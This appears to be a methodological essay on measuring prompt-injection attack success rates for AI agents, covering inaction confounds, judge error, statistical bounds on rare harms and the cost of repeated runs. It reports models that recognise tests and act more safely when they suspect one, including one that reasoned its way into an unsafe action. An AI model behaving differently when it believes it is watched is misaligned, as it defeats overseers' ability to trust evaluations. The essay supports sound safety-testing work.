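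ASR = share of cases in which the agent acts × ASR among those cases

Multiplying the share of cases in which the agent acts by the ASR among those cases gives 0.946 × 0.328 = 31.0% without the defense and 0.408 × 0.119 = 4.9% with it. How much of the drop is due to inaction depends on the order in which the two changes are applied. Applying the lower activity first removes 17.6 points, while applying it after the ASR among acting cases has fallen removes only 6.4. By either figure, part of the reported gain comes from the agent no longer acting. The cases in which it still acts may also be unusually easy or hard to attack.

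Stopping is a reasonable response to a suspicious email if the agent stops only when it meets an attack and otherwise does its job. Mistral-Nemo-12B completed just 2.3% of the users' tasks with or without the warning, so the benchmark could hardly detect whether the warning made it less useful. Qwen3.5-9B also became less active, and its task success fell from 33.5% to 18.0%. Testers can check for such losses by recording tool calls and task success in the same runs and analyzing both with the same design.

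An agent can have a low attack success rate (ASR) partly because it completes few tasks. In SkillSafetyBench's Codex runs, MiniMax-M2.7 looked safer than GPT-5.5, with an ASR of 33.5% compared with 41.8%, but it completed only 27 of the 155 tasks, while GPT-5.5 completed 66. Among completed tasks, attacks succeeded in 12 of 27 (44%) for MiniMax and 23 of 66 (35%) for GPT-5.5. These samples are too small to show that GPT-5.5 resists attacks better, and they contain different tasks, but they don't support the claim that MiniMax resists attacks better. But a low ASR does not always come from inaction. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had the lowest ASR of the nine model-scaffold combinations and the second-highest task success.

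Some of GPT-5.5's results are ambiguous because the provider's safety system halted certain runs with tampered runtime software, and the benchmark recorded that no attack was observed. These runs count as evidence about the product, which includes the safety system, but they don't show whether the model itself would have resisted the attack. GPT-5.5's attack success rate on this group of attacks was 11.5%, compared with 30.8% for GPT-5.4, and the halted runs may explain some of the gap.

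A defense can also keep the agent from reaching the planted instruction, as in Malla and Siby's tests. *MetaPI* (2026) therefore reports a net attack success rate (ASR) over all attacks and an effective ASR that excludes attacks the agent never reached. If 12 of 100 attacks succeed against a defended agent that never reached 40 of them, the net ASR is 12% and the effective ASR is 20%. If an undefended agent reached all 100 attacks and fell for 20, its effective ASR would also be 20%, so the defense may not have made the agent any better at resisting the attacks it reached.

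#### When two attack success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem more generally. It mainly covers jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse, but its argument also applies to agents. An attack success rate (ASR) estimates the probability that an attack succeeds under a threat model, which specifies what counts as success, which goals the attacker may have and what the attacker can do.

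Two attack success rates (ASRs) are comparable if comparing their underlying probabilities makes sense (conceptual coherence) and each ASR is a valid measurement of its own probability (measurement validity). Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. If a new treatment's two-year survival rate is higher than an old treatment's three-year rate, that doesn't show the new treatment is better, no matter how many patients took part.

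Comparisons of attack success rates (ASRs) sometimes mix different measures, for example when one study counts single attempts and another counts an attack as successful if any of many attempts works. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts, and a 98% chance in 400. By the same arithmetic, if a judge wrongly reports success in 1% of attempts, an attack that never works has about a 60% chance of appearing to succeed at least once in 90 attempts.

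Within a single well-designed experiment, both arms use the same definition and the same number of attempts, so conceptual coherence is easy to achieve. Measurement validity is harder, because the judge's errors can depend on the treatment. Suppose attacks succeed in 30% of cases in both arms. The judge recognizes 90% of the successes against the undefended agent but only 60% against the defended one, because the defense makes the agent apologize while it complies. The reported attack success rates are then 27% and 18%, and the defense seems to stop a third of successful attacks. Randomization cannot remove this error, because the defense itself causes the apologies that mislead the judge.

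The remedy is to check a sample of verdicts separately in each arm. Jin and colleagues did something similar for three agents, giving every trajectory to a language model that was not shown the original verdict. The model agreed with the benchmark's scoring program in 93% to 94% of cases, and no agent's ASR differed by more than 2 points between the two methods. This is reassuring for comparisons between those agents, but it is little evidence that scoring would stay accurate under a defense that changes how an agent writes.

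Even a valid attack success rate (ASR) counts every successful attack equally. A defense that stops many trivial attacks but lets through the few that empty a bank account would have a low ASR. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, objects that a yes-or-no verdict leaves out how harmful the resulting action was, and proposes a severity scale.

#### Models that recognize a test

An agent may also behave well because it has noticed it is being tested. Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use, using 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Their measure is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

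The researchers asked the models directly, so this measures ability. It does not show that models think about the question unprompted or act differently when they do. *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, provides some evidence on behavior. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of other episodes. Two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they seemed to suspect a test. But suspicion may simply be more common in episodes with an obvious hazard, which are easier to handle safely. In one episode, a model wrote that refusing might be the correct answer in a simulated test, but it decided that the test "probably wants the pour done" and poured.

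Experiments that edit a model's reasoning could show whether thoughts about being tested change its behavior or only coincide with it, but the results so far conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing such thoughts changed how often models acted covertly. In another experiment, with open-weight models, adding or removing them had at most small effects on the answers. Models may also recognize a test without writing that they do.

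Suppose, as a worst case, that an agent never falls for an attack when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half the cases in both arms, true ASRs of 30% and 20% appear as 15% and 10%. The defended agent still has the lower ASR, but both rates are half their true values. The comparison becomes misleading if the defense makes the test easier to recognize. A security warning, for example, might be unremarkable in a real mailbox but reveal the test in an artificial one. If the defense had no real effect and the true ASR were 30% in both arms, recognition rates of 20% without the defense and 60% with it would produce measured ASRs of 24% and 12%.

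A tester can treat realism as another factor by running both arms in a crude environment and a convincing one. If the defense helps equally in both, recognition is a less likely explanation. The tester can use Li and colleagues' software to check how recognizable each version is. Adding this factor seems to be the most useful contribution experimental design can make here, but it requires an environment that the agent finds convincing.

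### Do averages inform deployment?

An average over random tool orders understates the threat from an attacker who can choose the worst order, by about 10 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Attackers can also choose the attack. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, but its measured ASR rose dramatically when NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it with attacks developed for that model. Averaging over the old attacks would not have predicted this increase.

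With a factorial design, evaluators can report each condition separately, including the worst one tested, but an untested condition may be worse. Bounite and Iklassov sampled seeds and orders at random rather than searching for harmful ones, so they describe their figures as lower bounds. A red team, a group that tries to break the system, can search for bad conditions directly. Once the team has found an attack, a controlled comparison can show how reliably it works and whether a defense stops it.

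An average across models may also be inaccurate for every one of them. In SkillSafetyBench, GLM-5.1's attack success rate was 16.8 points lower in Claude Code than in Codex, while MiniMax-M2.7's was 0.7 points higher. Averaged over the two models, the rate was about 8 points lower in Claude Code, which doesn't match the result for either model. When an interaction is this large, a company that uses one of the models needs the result for that model.

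#### Harms too rare to observe

The gravest harms are usually rare, and a test may well contain none. If each run independently fails with probability p, the chance of no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 300 independent runs, the bound is 1.0%. Testers often reach 300 runs by repeating a smaller number of tasks, but repeated runs of the same task are not independent. With 30 tasks, ten runs each and an assumed intraclass correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, so the 300 runs provide about as much information as 47 independent runs.

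| 300 runs without a failure | Equivalent independent runs | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 tasks, one run each | 300 | 1.0% |
| 30 tasks, ten runs each, ICC of 0.6 | 47 | 6.2% |
| 30 tasks, ten identical runs each | 30 | 9.5% |

The last row covers an agent on a deterministic server. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) points out that repeating an identical request to such a server replays the same run and adds no new observation.

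Testers have to assume how strongly failures are correlated between runs of the same task, because a record without failures contains no information about it. Consider two agents that both fail in 1% of runs. The first fails at random on any task, and 300 runs would show no failures 5% of the time. The second always fails on one task in a hundred and never on the others. A test with 30 tasks would show no failures 74% of the time, however many times the tester runs each task.

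Published results of zero are often hard to interpret for this reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected results from AI developers in which a dangerous behavior never or hardly ever occurred. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Google's Gemini report also counted tasks, but with 5 to 30 attempts depending on difficulty. None of these counts can be used directly as n in the formula, and a "0%" reported without a count supports no bound.

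Testing for very rare harms can take an impractical number of runs. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes that 50 trials will miss an event with a probability of 0.1% about 95% of the time. To bound a failure rate at 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 independent runs without a failure, and an assistant that handles a million requests could still cause 100 failures at that rate. Comparisons take even more runs. Showing that a defense halves a failure rate of 0.1% would take about 47,000 independent runs per arm for 80% power.

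Some failures will also be of a kind no one has seen before. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) sorted the failures in 4,961 recorded agent sessions into 538 categories, then drew sessions at random to simulate testing. As more sessions were drawn, the probability that the next one would contain a new kind of failure fell slowly, from about 15% to just under 10%.

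More elaborate statistics can support stronger claims from the same data, but only by adding assumptions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives bounds on the probability that an agent completes a dangerous multi-step task within a given number of attempts. It warns that the bounds depend on assumptions that audits do not test, and can change substantially if those assumptions change. For rare harms, experimental design mostly prevents overconfidence. A tester who counts 47 runs instead of 300 will correctly make a weaker claim.

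### Cost, and the claims that justify it

Bounite and Iklassov used 0.5 to 2.4 GPU-hours, depending on the model, for one run of Agent Security Bench's 400 cases. A comparison with eight shared keys needs 16 such runs, or 8 to 38 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $1 per GPU-hour, the comparison costs less than an hour of an engineer's time.

These were small open-weight models doing short tasks. Bounite and Iklassov ran no defense experiments on Llama-3.1-70B because each run needed about 2,000 model calls on two GPUs. Running SkillSafetyBench once on nine combinations of model and scaffold takes 1,395 agent runs, many of them long, and eight repetitions would take 11,160. Jin and colleagues repeated only 60 cases for one combination, citing the number of extra runs and model calls.

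Several of the precautions need no additional runs. A tester can shuffle the tools separately for each case, alternate the arms in random order, mark failed runs as inconclusive, and record tool calls and task success. Almost any published safety claim would probably justify these steps.

Repetition is what costs money, and a pilot shows how much of it a claim needs. If two runs of the same agent disagree on a share D of n cases, and this holds in both arms, then detecting a difference of δ with 80% power at the 5% level takes about

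K = 7.84 × D/(nδ²)

runs per arm. The answer applies to the tested cases only. For Llama-3.1-8B, with D = 13.6% and 400 cases, a 5-point difference needs one or two runs per arm, a 2-point difference seven and a 1-point difference 27. An agent as steady as Qwen3-8B, with D = 2.3%, needs only one or two runs even for 2 points.

For an agent as erratic as Llama-3.1-8B, eight or more runs per arm make sense when the expected difference is only a point or two and someone will act on the result. This may apply to a company choosing between two closely matched defenses for a product, or to a team publishing a benchmark ranking of agents with similar scores. By the formula, one or two runs per arm would usually have been enough to detect the sandwich defense's 4.8-point reduction. But the formula assumes that the tester knows D and that the cases vary independently. A randomization test on matched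 runs assumes neither, but it needs at least six pairs to reach the 5% level, however large the effect. A developer screening a dozen early ideas can run each once with shared tool orders, then repeat only the one or two that look promising, using fresh keys.

Two runs per arm are enough for the margin test when the effect is as large as the 26 points on Mistral-Nemo-12B, and the money for more runs is better spent on testing whether the agent still does its work. Further repetitions of the same tasks add very little support to a claim that an agent will almost never do something catastrophic. The budget for testing that kind of claim should go to new tasks and to people who try to make the agent fail.
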